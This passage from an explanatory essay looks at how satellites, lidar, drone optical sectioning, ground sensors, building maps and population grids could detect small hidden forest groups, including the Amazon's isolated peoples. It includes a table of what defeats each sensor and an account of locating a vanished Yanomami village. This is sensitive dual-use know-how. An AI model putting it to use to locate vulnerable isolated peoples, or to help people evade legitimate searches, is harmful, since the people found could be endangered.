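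For the imaginary group, NISAR's main effect is that cloud no longer hides them. Their garden would fill about 25 pixels at a resolution of 10 metres, and clearing it would change the radar echo at once, even in the rainy season. Radar images are grainy, and analysts smooth them by averaging neighbouring pixels or images from several dates, which can easily hide a clearing much smaller than this one. The shelters would be even harder to detect, because thatch and poles under trees look much like the rest of the forest, while metal roofs and straight walls send back strong echoes.

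The European Space Agency's Biomass satellite, launched in April 2025, is the first to use radar with a 70-centimetre wavelength from orbit. The radar can penetrate the densest canopies (Scipal, Albinet and colleagues, 2026, *BIOMASS*), but its images have a resolution of only 50 metres, which limits its use for finding hidden forest camps.

The Biomass satellite's images are coarse because international rules allow its radar a bandwidth, or range of frequencies, of only 6 megahertz. A radar separates two objects by the difference in the time their echoes take to return, and a wider bandwidth lets it measure shorter differences. The smallest separation it can measure along the beam is *c*/2*B*, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth. For Biomass this is 25 metres, which stretches to between 45 and 64 metres on the ground because the beam arrives at a slant. The whole garden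 would be a single pixel, and image processing could not recover a 6-metre shelter from it.

Biomass is also slow, taking 504 days to complete its first map of the world's forests and 273 days for each later one. It has to stay switched off over most of North America and Europe because the US military's radars for tracking objects in space use the same part of the spectrum. Its maps show forest height and biomass averaged over squares 200 metres wide. The satellite is no use for finding a camp, but its model of the ground beneath the trees could help somebody plan a drone search.

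### Lasers from aircraft

Airborne lidar gives a much finer picture of the ground under trees. An aircraft fires hundreds of thousands of laser pulses a second and times their reflections. Most pulses hit leaves, but some pass through gaps and reflect off the soil. Software discards the reflections from vegetation and maps the bare ground from the rest.

In 2018, Marcello Canuto and colleagues reported that a lidar survey of 2,144 square kilometres of forest in northern Guatemala had revealed more than 61,000 ancient Maya structures, many of them unknown to people who had worked nearby for years. But the Maya built platforms and causeways of stone and earth that have kept their shape for a thousand years, whereas a shelter of poles and palm leaves barely alters the ground. Software that removes vegetation from the data may also remove the shelter's roof, so an analyst would have to check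 the unfiltered data to find it. Lidar can detect a path worn into a deep groove, but a newer path may differ in height from the soil beside it by less than the measurement error.

Lidar also covers little land, because an aircraft or drone has to fly over it in closely spaced lines. Vinicius Peripato and colleagues (2023) searched a large collection of lidar data from the Amazon for ancient earthworks, but it covered only 5,315 square kilometres, or 0.08 per cent of the region. NASA's space lidar, GEDI, covers much more of the world, but it measures forest height in circles 25 metres wide with wide gaps between them. A circle could fall on the camp and show nothing unusual.

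### Looking through gaps from many angles

None of the sensors described so far detects a person standing under a tree. A thermal camera on a low-flying drone can record body heat, but leaves block most of it, and branches in the sun can look as warm as skin. Since at least 2018, a group at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, has been working on a method to overcome these problems, which it calls airborne optical sectioning.

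The drone takes many overlapping thermal images as it moves, each from a slightly different angle, so the gaps in the canopy reveal different parts of the forest floor. Software projects the images onto a model of the ground and averages the values at each spot. A warm body stays in one place, so its signal builds up, while the branches above it appear in a different place in each image and blur away. The drone's flight path acts as an enormous lens, on the same principle as a radar satellite.

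If a line of sight from the drone has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a given spot on the ground, a single image will probably miss the spot. With 30 images, the chance of at least one clear view is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The true figure is lower because some of the same branches block neighbouring images. A single clear view among 30 also shows up only faintly when the images are averaged.

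Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, tested the method in conifer, broadleaved and mixed forest near Linz. Volunteers lay on the ground, still or moving only a little, like injured hikers. The drone flew about 35 metres up and took about ten minutes to capture some 300 to 400 images over a plot 30 metres square. The researchers trained the software on images of people in an open meadow and of empty forest. Across ten test flights, it found 53 of 57 people and raised two false alarms, one for a dog. The combined images scored 92 per cent on a standard measure that penalises both missed people and false alarms, compared with 25 per cent for single images.

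The drone found 9 of 12 people in mixed forest and 44 of 45 in the other woods. Some flights covered the same plot with the same volunteers, so the 57 cases are not fully independent.

Ten minutes for a plot smaller than a football pitch is far too slow for a search. In 2021 the same team cut the number of images to about 30, taken along a straight line, and did all the processing on board the drone. *An Autonomous Drone for Search and Rescue in Forests* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021) reports 17 flights in which the drone found 38 of 42 people. Eight of these flights followed a fixed route, covering about 6 hectares in total, and on them the drone found 30 of 34 people with one false alarm.

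The drone chose its own route on the other nine flights. The team gave it a rough map of where a missing person was likely to be, and it flew first to the most promising squares nearby. If the software detected even a weak sign of a person, the drone crossed the spot again at right angles. A real person usually became clearer on the second pass, while a patch of warm ground faded. The drone found all eight people and raised no false alarms. Without the second passes, it would have been wrong on four of the nine flights. Eight people is a small sample, and a method that misses one person in three would find all eight about one time in 25.

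The tests also favoured the drone. All the flights took place between October and April, because the method needs a person to be warmer than their surroundings, and some of the broadleaved trees would have been bare or thinning. Nobody lay under a roof or tried to avoid the camera. A tropical rainforest is warm all year, and only about 1 or 2 per cent of the sunlight reaches its floor. If each line of sight had a 2 per cent chance of getting through, 30 images would give a 45 per cent chance of at least one clear view. More images would help, but each would add less, and the person would appear fainter in the averaged image. The Linz results are good evidence that a drone can now find a person lying in the open in a European wood in autumn, but weak evidence about the imaginary group.

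The drone also searches slowly. At 1 metre per second, with a strip about 30 metres wide, it would need more than nine hours to search one square kilometre, and its batteries lasted 15 to 20 minutes. Early trials with a faster link to the camera suggested that it could take images while flying at 4 to 10 metres per second, which would cut the time to between 1 and 2.5 hours. Schedl and colleagues also mention petrol-engined drones that can fly for up to six hours.

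Early versions of airborne optical sectioning were poor at detecting walking people, because someone who moves between images blurs away along with the branches when the images are combined. Amala Arokia Nathan, Kurmi and colleagues (2022), in *Through-Foliage Tracking with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, mounted a row of cameras on one drone to take several views at once. They looked for unusual colours, and 97 per cent of the alarms from combined images were real, against 42 per cent from ordinary ones. Someone in green or brown would presumably be harder to detect this way than someone in red.

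The next step was to use several drones, which *Seeing through forest with drone swarms* (2023) tested only in simulations. In November 2025, the Linz researchers and German colleagues published field tests with six real drones in *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation*. The drones photograph the same spot together and move towards positions with a clearer view. A summary by the researchers, *The Forest Is No Longer a Hiding Place*, reports that the swarm followed people walking through thick woodland and located them to within 0.39 metres on average, with 93.2 per cent precision. Precision is the share of alarms that were real, so this figure does not show how many people the swarm missed. The summary's title goes well beyond the evidence, since the six drones followed only a few walkers and did not search a whole forest.

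Ordinary colour cameras may also be enough. Sheffer, Pinchover and colleagues (2026), in *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging*, used the colour photographs that the Linz drone took on the forest flights for the 2020 paper. They turned each set into a three-dimensional model of the wood, then deleted everything above ground level. They report promising results for detecting people compared with the thermal method, and the model can also show paths and cool objects that thermal images blur. Processing a plot took less than 25 minutes on a powerful laptop. The method works best under an overcast sky or at twilight, because direct sun leaves the forest floor in deep shadow. It failed on one of the twelve forest flights, probably because of low light.

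Such cameras are cheaper and lighter than thermal cameras or lidar, so more people could afford to search this way. It's less clear how well any of these methods will work in rough conditions. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) tested optical sectioning on a computer-generated forest. It lists problems a real flight would face, including vegetation moving in the wind, changing light and errors in the camera's recorded position.

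### Phones, microphones and DNA

The canopy doesn't block ground sensors, because they sit beneath it. Most record only what comes close, so whoever places them needs to know roughly where people will pass.

The exception is the mobile phone, whose signals reveal its position. A network can identify which mast a phone is using, which places the phone within a few hundred metres in a city but often only within several kilometres in the countryside. The industry body GSMA estimated in 2025 that about 4 per cent of the world's people, some 300 million, lived outside mobile broadband coverage. Another 3.1 billion had coverage but did not use mobile internet.

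The uncovered share of the land is much larger, because operators build masts where customers live. Papers on future 6G networks often say that masts cover only about a fifth of the world's land, but that figure is rough and hard to trace to an original measurement. Since 2025, some ordinary phones have been able to send messages through Starlink satellites where there is no mast.

Radio transmissions can reveal where people are even when they are outside the networks. Companies such as HawkEye 360 fly clusters of small satellites that pick up the same transmission at slightly different times, and use the differences to work out where it came from. They can locate ships' radars, satellite phones and some hand-held radios, but not a group that transmits nothing, no matter how many satellites there are.

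Camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists strap to trees, photograph people as readily as animals, but only within about 10 to 20 metres. A camera on a regular path may photograph everyone who uses it, but one placed at random in a forest may not photograph anyone for years.

Rainforest Connection, a nonprofit that puts microphones in trees to catch illegal loggers, says its devices can detect a chainsaw about a kilometre away. Conversation carries much less far, and rain, insects and running water drown it out. Seismic sensors in the ground can pick up footsteps at some tens of metres, depending on the soil, but large animals also set them off. American forces scattered both microphones and seismic sensors along jungle trails in the Vietnam War. A modern device can do more of the analysis itself and send only an alert, which saves its battery, but it still covers only a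 small area.

Human DNA is the newest of these traces. People constantly shed skin cells and hair, and they leave DNA in water when they wash. David Duffy's group at the University of Florida reported in 2023 that it had recovered human DNA from rivers, from footprints in sand and from the air of an occupied room. Some of it was good enough to show a person's sex and probable ancestry. The researchers found human DNA almost everywhere they looked near people, but found none near the source of an Irish river, upstream of any houses.

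That result suggests a way to search a whole valley, since a stream gathers traces from all the land above it. A positive sample would show only that somebody had been upstream recently, perhaps a hunter or a previous researcher. DNA breaks down within days in warm water and becomes more diluted as the river grows. Somebody also has to collect the water in person without adding their own DNA to it. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method for finding an unknown camp.

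### Which sensor records which trace

The table applies only if a working sensor passes over the place at the right time. It does not cover whether a person or software would then notice the trace among millions of similar images.

| Trace | Sensors that can record it | What defeats them |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Optical satellites; NISAR's radar; Biomass for large clearings; lidar | Cloud for optical satellites; very small size; regrowth; natural gaps that look the same |
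| Fire | VIIRS for larger fires; FireSat for fires of about 5 metres by 5; thermal cameras on drones | Small or short fires; closed canopy; thick cloud; hot ground in daytime |
| Body heat | Thermal cameras on drones, best with many combined views | Dense leaves; warm surroundings; a roof; short flying time |
| Path | Sharpest optical satellites in open country; lidar if the path is deeply worn; colour cameras on drones | Closed canopy for satellites; light use; lack of light on the forest floor |
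| Building | Sharpest optical satellites; radar if the roof is metal; lidar | Closed canopy; thatch and other natural materials; software that removes the building with the trees |
| Radio | Mobile masts; satellites that locate transmitters | Silence; for masts, distance from the network |

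## How does machine analysis find people, and what does it miss?

A garden or a roof can appear in a satellite image without anybody noticing it. Analysts examine every monthly image of the Yanomami territory by eye, but satellites take too many images of the rest of the world for people to search them all. Software can search them, and researchers have used it to map billions of buildings and to estimate how many people live in almost every square kilometre of land. Several of these researchers acknowledge that their maps can miss small, isolated settlements.

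### From an image to a settlement on a map

In *GlobalBuildingAtlas*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) map 2.75 billion buildings worldwide, using Planet Labs' three-metre-resolution images to fill gaps in earlier maps. Their method includes most of the steps needed to search for settlements.

Planet Labs corrects the images before anyone analyses them. Its software moves each pixel to its true position on the map, allowing for hills and the tilt of the camera, and adjusts the colours for haze. Otherwise, comparing images from two dates would show false changes everywhere, because shifting an image by one pixel moves the edge of every roof.

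The next problem is cloud, so Zhu and colleagues used only images with less than 10 per cent cloud, taken in 2019 or, failing that, in 2018, and joined the clearest parts into a mosaic. They needed about 800,000 images, with a combined area of some 230 million square kilometres. This is about one and a half times the world's land area because many images overlap.

Clouds make the task harder for a searcher who can't wait for a clear day. Stricker, Iwamura and Kise (2026), in *CBEN*, tested programs that recognise types of land cover in European satellite images. Programs trained on clear images scored 23 to 33 percentage points lower on cloudy ones, even though they also had radar images. Training them on cloudy examples recovered 17 to 29 points. Other software tries to replace clouds with an estimate of what lies underneath, often using images from other dates. That may be good enough for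 mapping forests, but the estimate could show trees where there is now a clearing.

The software then has to extract features, or patterns that help to tell one thing from another. Each pixel in Planet's images records brightness in blue, green, red and near-infrared light, but these four numbers alone may not distinguish a roof from bare rock. A neural network combines each pixel with its neighbours, first into simple features such as edges and then into larger ones, such as a rectangle with a shadow along one side. It learns these features during training, which adjusts the network until its output matches examples that people have labelled. Zhu and colleagues took their examples from 92 densely built urban areas and 15 regions without buildings, including forest and desert, so the network presumably had few remote hamlets to learn from.

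Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, released in July 2025, extracts features for the world's land in advance, condensing a year of optical, radar and other measurements of each 10-metre square into 64 numbers. Places with similar measurements get similar numbers, so a researcher can mark some known villages and have a simple program list the squares that resemble them. Google DeepMind reported an error rate 24 per cent lower, on average, than the other methods it tested. The tests covered subjects such as crops and land cover, and did not measure how well the system finds hidden camps. Using a year of data helps with cloud, but it dilutes anything that lasted only a few weeks.

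Classification turns the features into a decision. The GlobalBuildingAtlas network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a building, and the software marks a building wherever that probability exceeds 0.5. A second network cleans up the building outlines. Zhu and colleagues then deleted any detected building that was not near land already mapped as built-up, because cloud, snow and forest often caused false detections.

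This is sensible for a map of the world's cities, but it removes the buildings that someone searching for hidden people would look for. The choice of images had a similar effect, because Zhu and colleagues collected them only for 0.2-degree squares (about 22 kilometres across at the equator) where an older map, the Global Urban Footprint, showed some built-up land. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) reports that in one rural test area in Malawi, the older map detected only 6 per cent of the buildings, while a newer map detected 84 per cent. A single detected village is enough to include a whole square, so these gaps matter little in well-populated countryside. But a missed hamlet in nearly empty country would appear in GlobalBuildingAtlas only if one of the other maps that Zhu and colleagues merged with their own had recorded it.

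Change detection compares the same place on different dates. Microsoft's TEMPO estimates building density in squares about 77 metres across for every quarter from early 2018 to mid-2025. A researcher can subtract one quarter's map from the next to find new construction. Even with no trees covering them, the imaginary group's five shelters would fill only 2 per cent of one square, so TEMPO would probably miss them. A program that looks for lost forest would be more likely to detect their garden. Shifting cultivation, which made hill farmers harder to tax, makes them easier to detect this way because they clear a new patch every few years, while a settled village may look the same for decades.

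If a change looks suspicious, somebody can order a sharper image of the spot.

Software has therefore changed what analysts spend their time on. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested building maps against ORBITaL-Net, a collection of 1.49 million buildings that 30 analysts outlined by hand. GlobalBuildingAtlas contains more than 1,800 times as many buildings, and software outlined most of them. Analysts still have to label the examples and check what the software finds, and the amount of checking depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

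### How many of the alarms are real?

Suppose a program searches 10,000 square kilometres of forest, divided into one-kilometre squares, and ten of the squares contain a camp. It produces these results:

| | Camp | No camp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers usually call recall, is the share of real cases that a detector finds, here 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the detector correctly passes over, here 9,890 out of 9,990, or 99 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Here it is only 9 out of 109, or 8 per cent, even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

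Precision is low because camps are rare. The program wrongly flags only one empty square in a hundred, but there are nearly a thousand empty squares for every camp. If it searched a forest of 5 million square kilometres, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

Checking a sharper image of each suspicious square would reduce false alarms. If an analyst doing this were also right about 90 per cent of the camps and 99 per cent of the empty squares, about eight camps and one false alarm would remain. Precision would rise from 8 to 89 per cent, but sensitivity would fall to 81 per cent because the analyst would reject one of the real camps. These figures assume that the two checks fail for different reasons. A gap left by a fallen tree might be mistaken for a camp in both checks, and both would miss a camp under closed canopy.

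The searcher can also change the probability at which the program marks a building. Lowering this threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 will find more real buildings but raise more false alarms. A charity planning vaccinations might accept missing a hamlet in order to have fewer false alarms, while an army looking for a few fugitives might prefer the lower threshold, even if it means checking thousands of empty clearings.

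Software can now detect individual people in satellite images, but so far only in favourable places. For *Crowd Detection Using Very-Fine-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025), Xiao, Wang and colleagues labelled 120,141 people in images of China with pixels of about 30 centimetres. Most of the sites were places where crowds gather, such as the Forbidden City and Shanghai's Disney resort. A person covers about three pixels by three. Many of the images came from two Chinese satellites that record colour only at about 1.2 metres. Software merges the colour with a sharper black-and-white image, so a person's colour comes from a patch of ground wider than the person. The labellers compared images from different dates to avoid marking lamp posts as people, since lamp posts don't move.

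CrowdSat-Net, the network that Xiao and colleagues trained, found 60 per cent of the labelled people, and 73 per cent of its detections were correct. The average piece of ground in the collection is 77 metres square and contains 35 people. At these rates, the network would find 21 of them, miss 14 and raise about eight false alarms. Two additions designed for very small objects raised a combined score for sensitivity and precision only from 64 to 66 per cent, so image blur may matter more than the network's design.

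Xiao and colleagues suggest using the method to look for irregular migrants in thinly populated border regions and for poachers in wildlife reserves. Their test gives little idea of whether that would work. They removed every piece of the images without people, so the test can't show how often the network would raise false alarms over empty land, which makes up nearly all of a border region.

Empty forest contains no lamp posts or market stalls, so false alarms should be much rarer there. Suppose the network raised one false alarm for every thousand empty pieces of ground. An area of 10,000 square kilometres contains about 1.7 million such pieces, which would give 1,700 false alarms. If thirty people stood in the open and the network found 18 of them, about 1 per cent of its detections would be real. A group of people close together would be easier to pick out than one person, but they would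 have to be outdoors and clear of the trees when the satellite passed.

### Marking the software's work

The building maps do better than CrowdSat-Net, but their accuracy varies by region. Lahrichi and colleagues tested GlobalBuildingAtlas, TEMPO, the Overture compilation, and the European Commission's Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL). They compared each map's building area in small squares of ground with the area that the analysts had outlined. On GHSL's own grid of 100-metre squares, the errors added up to 32 per cent of the true building area for GlobalBuildingAtlas, 39 per cent for Overture and TEMPO, and 48 per cent for GHSL.

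All four maps did worse in Africa and Asia than elsewhere. GHSL's estimate of building area in Africa was more than twice the true figure, and giving every square there the same average value would have been more accurate. The other three maps underestimated total building area across all the test areas by about 7 to 21 per cent. New construction cannot explain this shortfall. The hand-labelled images have a median date of 2017 and all three maps are newer, so construction since then should have made their totals too high.

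TEMPO tracked differences in building area better in places with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre than in dense cities, so sparse settlement by itself did not seem to be a problem. This is encouraging for mapping ordinary farming villages. It is weaker evidence about a few thatched shelters in a forest, because a score based on total building area would hardly change even if every map missed them.

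The reference answers that researchers use to score the software may also be wrong. Allen, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *Manual Labelling Artificially Inflates Deep Learning-Based Segmentation Performance on RGB Images*, tested two programs that outline individual trees in drone photographs. At one site in Spain, people had outlined the trees by hand on the photographs. At another site in Spain and one in Finland, the researchers scanned the forest with lasers from the ground, which gave them an independent record of where each tree was.

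Allen and colleagues scored the programs by average precision, which approaches 1 as a program finds more of the trees with fewer false alarms. The better program scored 0.670 against the hand-made labels and only 0.094 against the laser scans at the other Spanish site. Part of the difference came from small trees beneath the canopy. The people who labelled the photographs had generally left these trees out, and the program missed them too, so the misses did not lower its score against the hand-made labels. When they considered only the tallest trees, the score against the laser scans rose to 0.365. Some of the remaining gap arose because two crowns can look like one from above, or one like two. The sites also had different tree species, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

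A program for finding people isn't necessarily seven times worse than its published score. The tree programs had to draw a tight box around each crown, while a searcher only needs to know that a roof or a person is there. A village in open country is also much easier to label correctly than a tree in a closed canopy.

The tests of CrowdSat-Net and the building maps share a weakness, because people made the labels for both by looking at satellite images. A shelter under closed canopy would be missing from both the labels and the map, so the test would record no error. These tests therefore measure sensitivity only to what an analyst could see from above. The drone tests near Linz did not have this problem, because the researchers knew where the volunteers were lying.

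### Are half of all rural people missing from the maps?

A population grid shows how many people live in each small square of land. Its makers usually divide a district's census total among the squares. In the simplest grids they divide it evenly, and in others they assign more people to squares where satellites show buildings, lights or roads.

A census might count 1,000 people in a district, with 900 in a town and 100 in hamlets under trees. If the satellite map shows only the town, a population grid that relies on it will put all 1,000 people there. The district total will be right, but the hamlets will appear empty.

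Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, checked such grids without relying on a census. When a new dam floods a valley, the residents have to leave, and the authorities usually count them because they are owed compensation. The researchers collected these counts for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries. They laid the outline of each reservoir over five population grids, using figures for five to nine years before the dam was finished, and added up the people inside. The outlines were on average too small, so the researchers raised the grids' totals by 23 per cent.

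All five grids showed far too few people. The shortfall ranged from 53 per cent for WorldPop to 84 per cent for GHS-POP, which uses GHSL's map of buildings. The other three fell between 65 and 68 per cent. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80 per cent in 2000 to 32 per cent in 2010, the last year tested. Láng-Ritter and colleagues suggested that censuses miss people in remote or dangerous places, and that satellite maps miss villages because of tree cover and coarse images. GHSL had found only about 4 per cent of the buildings in the rural test area in Malawi.

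Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, do not believe that the result holds for the countryside as a whole. If it did, the world would have between one and 2.6 billion more people than anyone has counted. People often leave long before a dam is finished. One of the three German reservoirs in the sample took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought up the settlements near the start. The grid could therefore correctly show an empty valley while the resettlement count still included its former inhabitants. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had repeated their analysis with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and got similar results, but even those maps would be too late for a 30-year project. The sample was also uneven, with 203 of the 307 reservoirs in China. Without China, one grid's shortfall shrank from 67 to 12 per cent, while WorldPop's grew from 53 to 71 per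 cent.

Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who made the grids, raised a more basic objection in a preprint called *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (2025). They explain that the grids treat lakes as permanent, so if a valley is a reservoir today, the grid for 2000 may show water and no people there, even though a village was still standing. The grids also leave out buildings that have since disappeared. Uhl and colleagues argue that most of the missing people are in the grid but in the wrong place, and that the problem affects less than 2 per cent of the world's rural population.

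This objection is strong because it implies that new reservoirs are among the worst places to test a population grid. *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, from the grid maker WorldPop, reports that the differences between datasets largely disappear when the comparison includes another five kilometres around each reservoir. But the grids draw on much the same censuses, so they could agree and still leave out anyone the census takers never met.

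Láng-Ritter and colleagues have since accepted part of the criticism. In a note added to Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, they write that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted. The dam study is therefore poor evidence that billions of people are missing from the world total.

It is better evidence that a grid can put people in the wrong place, which matters more to somebody trying to find them. An error of five kilometres makes no difference to a national vaccine order, but it leaves a searcher with nearly 80 square kilometres to cover. The problem also occurs away from reservoirs. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) found that GHS-POP put too many people in city centres and too few in outlying areas. Koebe and colleagues mention similar trouble detecting small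 settlements in the forests of the Colombian Amazon. Grids can disagree even in the United States, where census data are detailed. *Counting Coastal Populations* (2026), from Columbia University's research centre CIESIN, reports that estimates for the low-lying coast in 2020 differed by up to 6.4 million people, or 19 per cent.

In a grid of this kind, better satellite images would help place the people a census has counted, but they would not add anyone to the total. If software detected the shelters of a group that no census had reached, the grid would assign some of the district's recorded residents to them. Researchers can avoid this by surveying a sample of households and using the number of buildings to estimate the whole population, as some have done in the Democratic Republic of Congo. That method can include people missing from the census if their buildings are on the map.

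### What a map of roofs leaves out

Scott's officials discarded local detail so that they could compare households. A building map discards even more. GlobalBuildingAtlas records a home's outline and height, but not the residents' names, their crops or whether anybody still lives there. To identify the residents, a tax collector would have to link the building to another record, such as a land register or a phone account, or send someone to ask.

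Machine learning can nevertheless use details that no official would have thought to record. Scott distinguished *techne*, knowledge that can be stated as explicit rules, from *metis*, practical knowledge gained through long experience. A tracker who can recognise an old garden by the plants growing over it may be unable to explain exactly how. With enough labelled examples, a network could learn the same pattern without anyone writing a rule for it.

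In *High Modernism made our world* (Programmable Mutter, 2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that large language models fit neither of Scott's categories. They simplify the text they are trained on, but not into anything like a rule. Farrell leaves open whether they can do better than older bureaucracies at capturing the kind of knowledge Scott valued.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send money to the country's poorest people but had no complete register of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) describe how it used machine learning to estimate poverty from satellite images and phone use. The system wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the geographical rules the government had considered. The phone data contained useful local information that rules based on districts ignored. But the researchers estimate that the system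 excluded 9 to 35 per cent more than a full register built by interviewing households would have done. They also had to survey households to train the system, and it could not assess anybody without a phone.

In "The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism" (2023), Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade argue that machine learning sorts people into categories as a bureaucracy does, but that the people being sorted can no longer see how. An old tax register was crude, but its categories were printed at the top of the page, so a family could dispute an entry or arrange its life to avoid one. Scott's hill farmers knew that the collector wanted grain, so they could plant cassava. Someone whose clearing resembles a village on AlphaEarth's 64 unnamed numbers has no printed categories to show what gave it away, and the official who receives the alarm may not know either.

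## What do searches for the Amazon's isolated peoples show?

Researchers have tested building maps and crowd detectors mostly on people who were not hiding. The Amazon's isolated peoples, who live without phones, lamps or radios, are a harder test. Isolated peoples, often called uncontacted, are Indigenous groups that avoid sustained contact with outsiders. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by the London-based Indigenous rights group Survival International, reports that they know other societies exist and that most have metal tools they traded for, found or took. Many stay away because they or their ancestors survived massacres, slavery or epidemics.

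The isolated peoples are avoiding loggers and low-flying aircraft, and they have probably never heard of satellites. The searches therefore measure how visible ordinary forest life is from above. People who knew about satellites and tried to hide from them might be harder to find.

### A program trained on 25 villages

Robert Walker, an anthropologist at the University of Missouri, has led much of the satellite work. Walker and Hamilton (2019), in *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, trained a program on 25 uncontacted and 500 contacted villages. They and their students had found the uncontacted villages by searching high-resolution satellite images, with help from official maps and reports of flights over the forest.

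The program used 11 features of each village. One was the largest area of forest that people had cleared there in any single year, taken from a map based on Landsat's 30-metre images. The others were elevation, the population density of the region, the distances to the nearest populated place and the nearest lights at night, and six measures of distance from rivers. The program built 1,000 decision trees from these features, each a chain of yes-or-no questions that classified a village as contacted or uncontacted. Because uncontacted villages were rare among the examples, Walker and Hamilton counted a village as uncontacted if a fifth of the trees classified it that way, instead of requiring a majority.

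In each test, the program was trained on all the villages except one and then classified the one left out. This was repeated for every village. The program correctly identified all 25 uncontacted villages, a sensitivity of 1.0, and 98 per cent of the contacted villages, a specificity of 0.98. It misclassified about ten contacted villages as uncontacted. Uncontacted villages generally had smaller clearings, stood on higher ground and were farther from lights and towns than contacted ones.

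These scores overstate the program's performance. Walker and Hamilton chose the one-fifth threshold by trying 99 thresholds on the same test, which inflates the result. The sample was also so small that a program that missed one village in nine would still get 25 out of 25 about one time in 20. A bigger problem is that the researchers tested the program only on places where they knew there was a village. It had to decide what kind of village each one was, so the test didn't measure whether it could find villages. Villages that satellites could not show were unlikely to be among the 25.

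Walker and Hamilton then used the program to look for villages they did not know about. They divided the land within 100 kilometres of five clusters of uncontacted villages into 2-by-2-kilometre squares. The search picked up many gaps left by landslides and storms, because the program had been trained only on villages. To remove most of these gaps, they ignored any clearing smaller than half a hectare, which left 20 clearings.

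They could get sharp images of only eight of the 20 clearings. Five looked natural and three contained villages, a precision of 37.5 per cent. People had abandoned two of those villages years before, one in 2004. The third had a longhouse and fresh clearings, so only one of the eight sites seemed inhabited. The half-hectare rule would also have excluded the imaginary group of thirty people, whose garden covers a quarter of a hectare.

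### False alarms across the whole Amazon

Suppose a program like this searched 5.5 million square kilometres of forest, roughly the whole Amazon, in squares of 2 by 2 kilometres. There would be 1,375,000 squares. If 200 of them held an inhabited village, and the program found every one but wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the other squares, it would raise about 27,500 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

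The 2 per cent comes from contacted villages, however. Most squares of empty forest have no clearing, so the program would probably flag few of them, and the true rate could be much lower. It might flag squares with a landslide far more often.

Walker and Hamilton's own search gives another rough estimate. Their five circles, each with a radius of 100 kilometres, cover at most 157,000 square kilometres, or about 39,000 squares. The search produced 20 alarms after the researchers removed the small clearings. At that rate the whole Amazon would produce about 700, which would be a manageable list. The figure would be higher if the circles overlap, and other parts of the forest may have more or fewer landslides.

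Even 27,500 flagged squares might be manageable. Walker, Hamilton and Groth (2014), in *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia*, put the price of images with 50-centimetre pixels at about $10 per square kilometre. Images of all the flagged squares would therefore cost $1.1 million, against $55 million for the entire forest. An analyst who spent five minutes on each square would finish in about 2,300 hours, a little over a year of full-time work. Because a second look costs so little, Walker and Hamilton expected to lower their threshold further. Low precision would therefore do little to protect a village from a government that wanted to find it, though it might stop a logger with few resources.

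Sharp images don't always show what a clearing is, and none were available for 12 of the 20 clearings in the search. The 2014 paper also describes more than 30 clearings in a hilly national park in Peru that could have been mistaken for signs of settlement, but a flight showed that all were natural.

A searcher can also start with the land most likely to be inhabited. Kesler and Walker (2015), in *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia*, located 28 isolated villages in four Brazilian states and estimated from the size of their clearings that about 1,743 people lived in them. They then mapped 266,527 square kilometres of forest that resembled the villages' surroundings. A 2 per cent false-alarm rate would produce only about 1,300 false alarms there. But the map would lead a searcher away from any group living in an unusual place, and a group might choose such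 a place because nobody would expect people there.

### The village that disappeared

The Moxihatetea, an isolated group of fewer than 100 Yanomami who live in large, round communal houses, abandoned their village in late 2014. Flights over the forest showed that the house was empty, and in October 2015 the Yanomami association Hutukara raised the alarm, according to Survival International's *Yanomami tribe raises alarm as uncontacted Indians “disappear”* (2015). Illegal gold miners were working in the area, and people feared an attack. In March 2016, Walker, Kesler and Hill still listed the group's location as unknown in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* and said the group might have died out.

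Walker and Hamilton report that they had been searching Landsat data for the group, but the first sign of its new location came from NASA's satellite fire alerts. In May 2016 they ordered a sharp image of the spot. It showed people clearing large gardens around a new house with 17 sections, one more than the old house had. The researchers told Hutukara and Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, which sent an aircraft to confirm the finding.

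The group had moved 13 kilometres. Searchers knew where it had been and had both satellites and aircraft, but they did not find its house, which was 55 metres across, for a year and a half. A search today would probably be quicker because Sentinel-2 satellites, the first of which reached orbit only in June 2015, provide free images three times as sharp as Landsat's.

Detection through fire alerts also depended partly on luck. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) traced the Moxihatetea to four village sites over 23 years. Satellites detected fires at only one of them, the site where the group reappeared in 2016. If the group had burned smaller patches that year, it might have stayed missing for longer.

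### Gardens and footprints

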